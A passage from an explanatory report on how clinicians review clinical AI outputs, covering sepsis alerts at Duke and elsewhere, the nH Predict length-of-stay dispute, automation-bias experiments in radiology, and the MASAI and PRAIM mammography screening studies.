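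Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill patients were, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest. The study was prospective but not randomised. Clinicians probably confirmed the clearest cases fastest, so differences between the patients, rather than the alert, may explain part of the gap. Suchi Saria, who led the work, also founded a company that sells the technology.

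Mirugwe says TREWS did better than Epic's model largely because nurses and intensive care doctors were involved from the start, but accepts that the systems differ in other ways. The results suggest that busy clinicians will answer an alert that is often right, fits into the record and can wait for more information.

### A nurse between the model and the doctor

At Duke University Hospital, nurses from the rapid response team are the first to screen the list from Sepsis Watch, the hospital's own sepsis system. Duke chose not to send alerts straight to emergency doctors because its earlier alerts had tired out the staff without improving patients' outcomes. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues) describes the nurses' screening.

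The system checks every five minutes for patients who already meet the criteria for sepsis and updates every patient's risk hourly. A nurse reviews the patients on a tablet or phone and marks each as needing treatment, monitoring or no further evaluation. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch™*, the nurse then contacts the emergency physician in charge of any patient who may need care. The emergency staff make the diagnosis and give all the treatment. If they confirm that the patient needs sepsis treatment, the nurse adds a note to the record so that the next doctor can finish the remaining steps.

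This arrangement protects emergency doctors from many false alarms, and a nurse who reviews alerts all day has a better chance of learning how the model fails. But she is often elsewhere in the hospital, relying on the same record the model uses, while the doctor she phones can examine the patient. Either reviewer can also reject a correct alert. If the nurse passes on 90% of correct alerts and the doctor acts on 90% of those (invented figures), only 81% lead to treatment.

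Duke changed the software to make a wrong dismissal easier to reverse. The first version let nurses hide a patient for 12 hours, but the second keeps everyone in the emergency department visible on one of four lists. Nurses can therefore still see a patient they have screened out when new blood results arrive, which may change the assessment.

Duke has since introduced an alert for general deterioration, which went live at its main hospital in May 2025. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation reports that it sent 3,966 pages about 1,437 hospital stays by mid-April 2026, nearly three per stay. The institute gives an average of 8.7 pages a day, but those totals work out at about 12. Each page includes the patient's bed and a warning that the risk of deterioration in the next 12 hours is high, but not the reason, although Duke plans to add clinical details. After each page, the software sends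 no more about that patient for six hours. The gap was originally four hours, and lengthening it reduces interruptions but delays any second warning.

At Duke Raleigh Hospital, a nurse who gets a page reads the patient's chart and then briefly assesses the patient at the bedside. If the patient is getting worse, she calls the rapid response team. Otherwise, she tells a doctor and the bedside nurse about any concern. She also writes a note and puts the patient on her list for the next 24 hours. The nurses' leaders compare the number of pages with the number of notes to estimate roughly how often a page leads to a documented check.

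A third Duke hospital logged 119 alerts in early 2026, before its nurses received any. This practice of running a model on live patients while hiding its output is called shadow mode. It lets the hospital check how well the alerts match transfers, emergencies and deaths, and whether its nurses could handle the workload, before the alerts affect care.

### When the alert becomes an order

Nurses' accounts show how an alert can come to be treated as an order rather than a suggestion. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026), Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, describes an elderly woman who arrived in the emergency department with very low blood pressure. The hospital's system flagged sepsis, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart then noticed a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he feared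 the fluid would end up in her lungs.

The charge nurse told Hart to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, which raised the patient's blood pressure without adding fluid. This is Hart's account. The hospital would not comment on the case but said that AI supports its staff's judgment and does not replace it.

The alert may have been correct. Hart objected that the usual treatment could harm the woman, not that she didn't have sepsis. A button for confirming or dismissing sepsis wouldn't have captured his objection, and the protocol had turned a predicted diagnosis into an instruction to treat. The Kansas template lets clinicians override alerts without penalty, but a bedside nurse may not feel free to do so after a direct order from a senior colleague.

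Too many alerts can also take staff away from other patients. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimates that about half of the alerts from its central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one, which Mitchell says pulls nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser says it tests and monitors its tools rigorously. A false-alert rate of 50% would be good for a sepsis model, but a model's accuracy doesn't measure the time staff spend checking every alert.

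Vague alerts are even harder to check. UC Davis Health tried a chest sensor called BioButton on a cancer ward for about a year. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, told Scientific American that its alerts reported changes in vital signs without giving details, and that she often followed up and found no problem. She says nurses were already spotting the sickest patients faster than the sensor did. UC Davis dropped the sensor because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

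### nH Predict and the forecast as a target

The best-known dispute about a length-of-stay forecast concerns the insurer UnitedHealth Group. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people over 65. They often pay for rehabilitation in a nursing home after a hospital stay. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long each patient would need this care, based on the records of earlier patients.

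In November 2023 the health news outlet STAT, citing internal documents and former employees, reported that managers had told naviHealth staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the forecast, and later within 1%. Staff who missed the target reportedly risked discipline. UnitedHealth said the forecasting tool, nH Predict, was a guide for families and care providers and was not used to make coverage decisions. It said those decisions followed Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

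If the reporting is accurate, no honest review could have consistently met the target of keeping stays within 1% of the forecast. For a forecast of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. Managers may have applied the target to averages rather than to each patient, but that wouldn't help much. Suppose a member of staff handles 100 patients with an average forecast of 20 days and a typical error of five days (an invented figure). Even if the model had no overall bias and she judged every case on its merits, her average would fall within 1% of the forecast only about three times in ten. To meet the target regularly, she would have to adjust patients' stays to match the forecast.

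Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota the same month. According to the complaint, the insurer stopped paying for the rehabilitation of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old with a broken leg and ankle, after 19 days of therapy. The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. They base this figure on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and they estimate that only about 0.2% of patients appeal.

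We can't infer much about the model's accuracy from the 90% figure. At those rates, 100,000 denials would produce 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would re-examine the other 99,800. People with strong cases are probably the most likely to appeal, and a reversal means that the decision to stop paying was wrong but doesn't measure the forecast's error in days. If so few patients appeal, appeals can't correct many mistakes, so catching them depends more on the company's internal review.

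In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed two to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The judge did not rule on whether the allegations were true. A separate lawsuit makes similar allegations against Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict.

In October 2024, the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported, from the insurers' own records, that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating parts of its review. The rise doesn't show that nH Predict caused wrongful denials, because the figures cover requests for approval in advance, whereas the lawsuit is mainly about ending care that has already begun.

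Since January 2024, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage plans to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history, the doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. The Medicare agency explained in February 2024 that a plan may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end care based on that prediction alone. The plan must first reassess the patient's condition. A physician or another suitable professional must also review any denial on medical grounds before the plan issues it.

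The former employees described an arrangement in which people were involved throughout. These people had better information than a nurse looking at only a forecast, because they could read a therapist's notes and see that a patient still couldn't climb stairs. But they allegedly weren't free to act on it, because disagreeing with the forecast counted against them. Joseph's hospital leaders, by contrast, had promised their nurses that nobody would use the forecast to judge individual staff.

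A target like this also hides the model's mistakes. If the insurer stops paying on the predicted day, most patients will leave on about that day, and the forecast will appear to have been right. The federal rule requires a new review of each patient but doesn't stop a plan from measuring its staff against a forecast, so a reviewer could read every note and still know which answer her manager expected. A regulator could check for this pressure by comparing forecasts with the dates coverage ended. If patients are reviewed individually, many of those dates should differ from the forecast by several days. If nearly all of them match, reviewers are probably rarely departing from the forecast.

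## In experiments, how often do clinicians catch the AI's errors?

A hospital rarely knows which of its AI outputs were wrong, so it can't easily measure how often clinicians catch the errors. Experimenters can, because they use cases whose answers they already know and make sure that some of the AI outputs are wrong. The better experiments also record what clinicians decide without the AI, because a radiologist who overlooks a cancer that the AI missed may have trusted the AI, or may have overlooked the cancer anyway.

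### Twelve wrong suggestions out of forty

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale running from normal to highly suggestive of cancer. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. These ratings were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which were a training set, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

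When the AI's suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 19.8% of mammograms, moderately experienced ones for 24.8% and very experienced ones for 45.5%.

Someone who copied every suggestion in the second set would have been right 70% of the time. Combining the published averages gives an accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced radiologists, 64% for the moderately experienced and 71% for the very experienced. Review by the first two groups therefore left more wrong ratings than accepting every suggestion would have.

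The study's design probably exaggerates these figures, which are the most alarming in this literature. The AI was simulated, 30% of its suggestions in the main set were wrong, and the ten correct suggestions at the start gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. The radiologists also never rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so if the 12 with wrong suggestions were harder than the rest, they would have rated some of them wrongly even without the AI.

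Some of the effect may come from receiving advice of any kind. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which was wrong for two of the eight. Human experts had produced all the advice, but some participants read that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The label made no significant difference to how often participants reached the right diagnosis. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but they were no better at rejecting it when it was wrong.

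About 28% of the radiologists were right on both cases that came with wrong advice and another 28% were right on neither, so radiologists caught 50% of the errors overall. The other physicians caught 38%. Gaube and colleagues call the people who got neither case right "susceptible", but two cases are too few to classify people this way. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of catching each error, a quarter would catch both and a quarter would catch neither by chance.

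### False alarms

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial software that marks aneurysms, weak bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. Nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, once with the AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. The software had marked something harmless, such as a looping vessel, on half of the scans. Here, too, the researchers built up the readers' trust beforehand by showing them five sample cases that the AI had got right. They also told the readers to look at the AI's marks before the original images.

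At the spots the AI had falsely marked, the three inexperienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count for the moderately experienced readers fell from 18 to 14, which could be due to chance, and the count for the very experienced readers stayed at 19. With the AI, the inexperienced readers also recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of these harmless findings, compared with 9 without it.

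Accepting the marks raised the share of real aneurysms that the inexperienced readers found from 69% to 100%. But the AI's only errors in this experiment were false alarms, so believing every mark could not make a reader miss an aneurysm. Two radiologists said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up a flagged finding even if they doubted it, as one would expect from the mock-juror experiments.

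False alarms had the opposite effect in a British experiment. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten readers from the NHS breast-screening programme read 60 mammograms, first alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI. The AI had marked a healthy breast on 14 of them. The readers correctly cleared 21% of these when reading alone and 39% with the AI.

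One explanation is that the marks came with scores, and a low score may reassure a radiologist who is already worried about a shadow. The software marked any region that scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman's mammogram with three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without the AI, but only two did with it.

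### Misses

When the AI missed a cancer, the same British readers did much worse with it than without it. On the 14 mammograms where this happened, their median sensitivity was 71% alone and 39% with the AI. A typical reader found 10 of the 14 cancers alone but only five or six with the AI.

Eye-tracking suggests how this happens. With AI, the readers' eyes settled on slightly fewer points per second in the missed cancers than without it (0.44 against 0.47). AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports a Dutch-led study in which radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast. That helps when the cancer is in a flagged area. Many of the radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said they trusted that the software was tuned for high sensitivity, and they showed little concern about what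 it might miss.

Every reader worked without AI first and with it second, so part of the drop could have come from readers becoming less inclined to recall women by the second round, rather than from the AI. That change would have led them to find fewer cancers and clear more healthy women, which is what happened. Still, a fall of 32 percentage points is large for readers with a median of 14 years' experience.

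To catch findings the AI missed, a reviewer has to search the whole image as if she had no software, but the software is often meant to save her time. Kim and colleagues found that average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds with AI.

### When the AI is better than its reviewers

In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than a hospital would accept. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic error rate. Three professors and ten residents diagnosed 100 photographs of eardrums, then diagnosed them again three months later with an AI that got the main diagnosis right in 95 of them. Of the 1,300 answers they gave each time, 64% were correct without the AI and 90% with it. In the second round, they corrected 384 of their initial errors and changed 46 correct answers to wrong ones.

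Only 13 of those 46 can be attributed to the AI. In the other 33, the AI's answer matched the clinician's first, correct answer, but the clinician still switched to a wrong one. People do change their minds about a difficult image when they see it again after three months.

Thirteen clinicians each saw the AI's five errors, so they had 65 chances to catch one. The published counts imply that they were right in 41 to 46 of these instances (63–71%) the first time, when they couldn't see the AI's wrong answer, and in exactly eight fewer when they could. They therefore caught 51–58% of the errors.

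They also rejected a lot of correct answers. Clinicians overrode the AI in 104 of the 499 cases where it disagreed with their first diagnosis, and their final answer was right in only 33 of them. Accepting everything would have given 95% accuracy, compared with the 90% they achieved. A hospital that encouraged these clinicians to override more often might have raised the catch rate while making more wrong diagnoses. (The photographs were easier than a real clinic's in one respect, since two experts had to agree on every diagnosis before a picture could be used.)

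An AI can also be wrong on cases that doctors find hard. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested an assistant that listens to a consultation and suggests diagnoses. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, using cases the researchers had chosen for their difficulty. The doctors' top three diagnoses included the right one in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 65% without it.

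The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 consultations where doctors could see it. In 29 of those 51 (57%), the doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion. Overreliance may not explain all of these matches, because doctors also made the same mistakes as the assistant when its suggestions were hidden. In the 120 consultations where they were hidden, the assistant was wrong in 47, and the doctor made the same mistake in 19 of them (40%). The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

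Any study that counts every answer matching a wrong AI output as automation bias will therefore overstate the problem. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with residents reading breast images, counts matches this way.

The published totals also give a rough catch rate for the consultations. Assuming that a diagnosis matching a correct suggestion always counts as correct, the doctors' first diagnosis was right in 6 of the 51 consultations where they saw a wrong suggestion (12%) and in 14 of the 47 where the wrong suggestion was hidden (30%). One of the paper's listed affiliations is the company that makes the assistant, though the data are public.

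In a Turkish experiment, the AI was always right. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, asked 231 emergency department doctors to look for collapsed lungs on 20 chest X-rays, first without the AI's marks and then with them. On the five subtle cases, the doctors initially answered "no" 339 times, and in 211 of those (62%) they ordered a CT scan after seeing the mark. The 62% is approximate because the survey's answer options were confusing and 30% of the answer pairs contradicted each other. The experiment couldn't measure how often doctors catch AI errors, but it shows the help a reviewer would lose by distrusting every flag.

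### Do explanations help?

A clinician who could see why the AI reached its answer might notice when the reason was bad. For images, the usual explanation is a heatmap, which colours the areas that most influenced the output.

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians catch AI errors in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised study with 457 hospital clinicians. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The researchers deliberately biased some of the AI models. For example, one gave high pneumonia scores to patients aged 80 or over.

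The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI. It rose by 2.9 percentage points with an ordinary model and fell by 11.3 points with a biased one. Adding heatmaps to the biased model reduced the fall only to 9.1 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted parts of the image unrelated to the disease, but most clinicians still didn't discount the output.

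A smaller, more recent experiment had a better result. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study led by the Milan radiologist Filippo Pesapane. Six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms three times: alone, with AI, and with AI plus heatmaps. The researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed its wrong ratings in 36.1% of readings without heatmaps and 17.8% with them. When they gave their own rating first, they changed a correct answer to match the AI's wrong one in 33.9% of readings without heatmaps and 17.2% with them.

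The two results may be compatible, since a breast radiologist can tell at a glance that a heatmap highlights normal tissue, while a hospital doctor who reads fewer X-rays may not. But the Milan radiologists always saw the heatmaps on their third reading of the same 200 mammograms, so some of the improvement may have come from knowing the images or the AI better by then. The study by Jabbour and colleagues is also far larger, so for now it is better evidence about clinicians in general.

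Explanations in words can fail too. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested software that underlines sentences suggesting autism in a child's records and then gives an overall verdict. The researchers had accidentally left in a sentence stating that one child, called River, had autism. The software's verdict was "no autism". Two of the six clinicians who used it on this case got the diagnosis right, compared with three of the six who read the same notes without it. These numbers are far too small to show that the software caused the difference, but most of its users evidently didn't find or didn't believe the sentence that contradicted its verdict.

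Clinicians still see a model's wrong answers when it explains them. Selective prediction, in which the model withholds the answers it is least sure of, would remove some of those wrong answers.

### The results together

The last column of the table shows the catch rate unless otherwise noted. Cells with several figures list them from the least to the most experienced group.

| Study | Wrong AI outputs | Right without AI | Right when shown the wrong output |
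|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 ratings | Not tested | 19.8%, 24.8%, 45.5% |
| Gaube and colleagues | 2 of 8 pieces of advice | Not tested | 38% (other physicians), 50% (radiologists) |
| Kim and colleagues, false alarms | 10 of 20 scans | 63%, 60%, 63% | 23%, 47%, 63% |
| Taib and colleagues, false alarms | 14 of 60 mammograms | 21% | 39% |
| Taib and colleagues, misses | 14 of 60 mammograms | 71% | 39% |
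| Yi and colleagues | 5 of 100 photographs | 63–71% | 51–58% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 51 of 140 consultations | About 30% | About 12% |
| Leroy and colleagues | 10 of 42 decisions | Not reported | 0 of 4, 4 of 6 |
| Pesapane's study, AI shown first | 60 of 200 ratings | Not reported | At most 64%, or 82% with heatmaps |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 3 of 9 patients | 73% | 62%, or 64% with heatmaps (average accuracy, not a catch rate) |

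Kim and colleagues' figures count only readers who were certain there was no aneurysm, so they are stricter than the others. Pesapane's figures are upper limits because a radiologist who doesn't follow a wrong rating can still choose a different wrong one.

Catch rates range from 0% to over 60%, too widely for one figure to describe clinicians in general. In most of the rows with an unaided comparison, though, clinicians did worse when they saw the AI's wrong output than when they didn't. Clinicians corrected many errors in these experiments, but they did not provide the independent check that hospital policies tend to assume.

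### Why experience helps only sometimes

In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, experienced readers caught the AI's errors more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, and very experienced readers were not swayed when AI falsely flagged aneurysms. But the NHS readers had a median of 14 years' experience and still overlooked most of the cancers that the AI missed. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024), Feiyang Yu and colleagues studied 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays and found that neither years of experience, nor subspecialty, nor familiarity with AI reliably predicted how much AI helped or harmed a radiologist. Wrong AI outputs tended to make their readings worse.

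How often clinicians catch the AI's errors probably depends largely on the type of error. If the AI marks a looping vessel as an aneurysm, the neuroradiologist looks at that spot, and she has seen hundreds of such vessels. If the AI misses a small breast cancer, no mark directs the radiologist to it, and knowing what a small cancer looks like doesn't help if she never looks at that part of the breast.

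Confidence also matters. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports that the inexperienced radiologists in the 2023 experiment rated the AI's accuracy at a median of 9 out of 10 and their own rating skills at 2. With those beliefs, it was reasonable to defer to the AI. Deferring was also sensible for beginners in the eardrum experiment. When junior residents rejected the AI's answer, they were right in 8 of 48 cases, compared with 11 of 26 for professors.

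A senior clinician can also catch more errors by paying less attention to the AI. In the autism experiment, clinicians who had finished their training were right in 4 of 6 decisions when the software was wrong and in 9 of 16 when it was right. The proportions are similar, as one would expect if they mostly ignored it. Trainees were right in 0 of 4 decisions when the software was wrong, but in 11 of 16 when it was right, a higher proportion than the trained clinicians managed.

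The studies also disagree partly because their groups are very small. The aneurysm experiment had three readers at each level and Pesapane's had two, so one unusually careful person could change a group's result. The study by Yu and colleagues doesn't have this problem, but its conclusion about experience concerns the AI's overall effect, and readers who benefit equally on average could still differ in how they handle its errors.

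Teaching clinicians about AI doesn't reliably keep its errors from misleading them either. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

### How the laboratory differs from a hospital

In most of these experiments, between a quarter and a half of the AI's outputs were wrong. The exception is the eardrum study, where one in 20 was wrong. Readers who see an error every few minutes may become suspicious and catch a larger share of errors than they would in a hospital, where the same software might be right for days at a time.

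Disease is also far more common in the test sets than in practice. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used one healthy woman for every woman with cancer. In the Swedish screening trial that Sánchez describes, standard reading found cancer in 5 of every 1,000 women. A high share of cancers can itself change how readers behave, because a radiologist who expects cancer on half the mammograms has much more reason to keep searching after the AI finds nothing.

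Other differences make errors harder to catch in the laboratory than in a hospital. The doctors who diagnosed eardrums had one still photograph and spent a median of three seconds on it, and the aneurysm readers learned a patient's age only if they asked. On a ward, they could examine the patient, look up earlier scans or phone a colleague. In most of these experiments, they had almost no information that the AI lacked.

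No patient could be harmed in the experiments. A radiologist who knows that missing a cancer could harm a real patient may search more carefully, but fear of being sued may also make her accept more false alarms. In practice, she also has a full list of scans to finish and will use the same software for years rather than an afternoon. If her trust grows with each correct output, by the third year she could catch a much smaller share of the software's errors than a two-session experiment would measure.

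## What happens to AI errors in routine care?

When a radiologist dismisses a flag in routine care, the patient goes home without a biopsy, and if the flag was right, the disease may not be discovered for months or years. Most studies of AI in hospitals therefore measure how much disease the whole workflow finds, which is easier than checking whether each dismissal was right. Breast screening has the best data, because programmes screen the same women every year or two and cancer registries record the tumours that appear in between.

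### MASAI: one reader for most women

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, Transpara software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. A radiologist still read every mammogram, but the AI group needed 44% fewer readings (61,248 against 109,692), according to Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*.

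From the start, radiologists saw Transpara's score for how likely a cancer was. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but it showed the marks only after the radiologist had read the images without them.

The table shows what happened at each score among the 39,690 women who had one. The figures come from an interim analysis by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*. "Extra high" means roughly the riskiest 1% of mammograms.

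| AI score | Women | Radiologists | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10, not extra high | 2,385 | Two | 72 | 33 |
| 10, extra high | 490 | Two | 136 | 4 |

At 50 mammograms an hour, the pace Lång and colleagues assume, a radiologist would read low-scoring mammograms for about 100 hours to find one cancer, knowing the software had rated them low risk. Lång and colleagues deliberately used the bias that AI introduces. They expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women with low scores and overlook fewer cancers in women with high ones. This may well be a good way to run a screening programme, but it makes the radiologist a less independent check on the AI's low scores.

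The six cancers in the first row are AI misses that a radiologist caught. To find out how many she also missed, researchers have to wait for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group (82 women) and 1.76 per 1,000 in the control group (93 women).

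The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening led to at most 20% more interval cancers, and it did. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports a 12% reduction, which overstates the result because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The evidence that AI helped to find cancers at screening is much stronger. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, with almost the same number of false positives (772 and 765). Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without.

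Calculating a catch rate would require a breakdown of the interval cancers by AI score. A retrospective study of Norwegian screening, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, gives a rough idea of that breakdown. The version of Transpara used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. If the second figure held in MASAI, about 45 of the 82 women with interval cancers had scores of 9 or below, so only one radiologist had read their mammograms. The other 37 or so had scores of 10, but two radiologists had cleared them.

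The figure of 37 is probably too high, because Swedish radiologists, who could see the AI's marks, would have found some of the cancers that Norwegian radiologists overlooked without AI. Many interval cancers also don't result from anyone's mistake. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which only 20–30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram.

The trial also doesn't show whether two radiologists without AI would have found more than six cancers among the low-scoring women, because it didn't run the software on the control group's mammograms. The team planned to store the trial's images for later analysis, so someone could still run the software on those mammograms and count the cancers that control-group radiologists found at each score.

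The trial provides more evidence on false alarms. Radiologists had instructions to recall women with an extra-high score unless the finding was an obvious false positive. In the interim analysis, they recalled 189 of the 490 women with such a score, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. At least 53 wrong flags therefore led to a recall. If the flags for the 301 women they did not recall were all wrong too, radiologists dismissed 85% of the wrong flags. That is an upper limit, because some of those 301 women may have had a cancer that was found later.

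Hernström and colleagues found almost the same recall rate for these flags in the full trial (38.9%), which they take as a sign of how important it is for radiologists to make the final decision. The rate does show that radiologists weren't simply obeying the software, but whether they were right to disagree depends on what happened to the women they didn't recall.

### PRAIM: two readers and an alert

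In Germany's PRAIM study, two radiologists independently read every mammogram, even when AI was used. If either was suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall the woman. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 461,818 women at 12 sites. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used software from Vara, a company that employs some of the authors.

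The software tagged mammograms as "normal" if it rated them clearly unsuspicious. It also had a "safety net" for those it rated highly suspicious. If a radiologist judged one of these to be clear, an alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert.

Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI software, so the groups weren't randomly assigned. Some preferred it for mammograms tagged normal and switched to their usual viewer for the rest, which left more cancers in the control group. After adjustment for this, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recall rates were about the same.

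The safety net data include how often radiologists accepted or rejected its alerts, which few other studies report. The software rated 3,959 mammograms in the AI group as highly suspicious, and the alert appeared for 2,233 of them. Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts and rejected 1,156. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

The most favourable assumption for the radiologists is that every woman who wasn't recalled was healthy. In that case, 2,029 of the 2,233 alerts were wrong. Radiologists rejected 57% of the wrong alerts on their own, and the consensus conference stopped another 26%. The remaining 17%, or 337 women, came back for tests and turned out not to have cancer. A group of colleagues therefore did much of the checking, rather than the person who saw the alert.

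The number of correct alerts that radiologists rejected is unknown. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge this and planned to use two to three years of follow-up to find out. If 5% of the rejected alerts were correct (a figure chosen for illustration), radiologists would have dismissed 58 cancers that the software had flagged, more than a fifth of all the cancers that the alerts identified.

Checking alerts also took time. The median reading time was 99 seconds for safety-net mammograms and 16 seconds for those tagged normal. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down because someone has to sort the true detections from the false ones.

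PRAIM also allows a rough comparison of misses, because the software scored the control group's mammograms too. The rates in this table are calculated from the published counts.

| Mammograms tagged "normal" | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Women recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Biopsies per 100,000 | 53 | 80 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 | 13 (20 women) | 23 (25 women) |

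Among mammograms that the software had wrongly tagged as normal, radiologists in the AI group found cancers at little more than half the control group's rate. They found 20, but would have found about 36 at the control group's rate. This drop is proportionally about as large as the one for missed cancers in the NHS experiment.

This evidence is only suggestive. With only 45 cancers in total, a gap this size would arise by chance roughly one time in 15 to 20. Radiologists may also have chosen which normal-tagged mammograms to read without AI, perhaps those where they already saw something odd. Still, this is about the closest thing in routine screening to the unaided comparison in the better experiments, and the difference is in the same direction.

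Even so, the software seems to have helped far more than it hurt. About 16 cancers may have been missed because of the normal tag, while the alerts led to 204 diagnoses. The other radiologist might have found a few of those anyway.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the normal-tagged mammograms. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% above the control group's (it was 17.6% above in the actual study), with 15% fewer recalls. Reading those 154,891 mammograms led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses, or about 95 recalls per cancer, compared with about seven in the AI group as a whole.

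### Aneurysms: flags that no radiologist saw

A study at Northwell Health, a large American health system, compared AI with radiologists on 3,856 CT scans of blood vessels in the head. Aidoc's software found 84.6% of aneurysms and radiologists found 71.8%, according to Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026). The AI's aneurysm flags were correct 78.2% of the time, compared with 92.7% for aneurysms reported by radiologists. The AI found 55 cases that radiologists had not reported.

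The percentages fit the following counts almost exactly.

| | AI | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Aneurysm cases found | 165 | 140 |
| Aneurysm cases missed | 30 | 55 |
| False positives | 46 | 11 |

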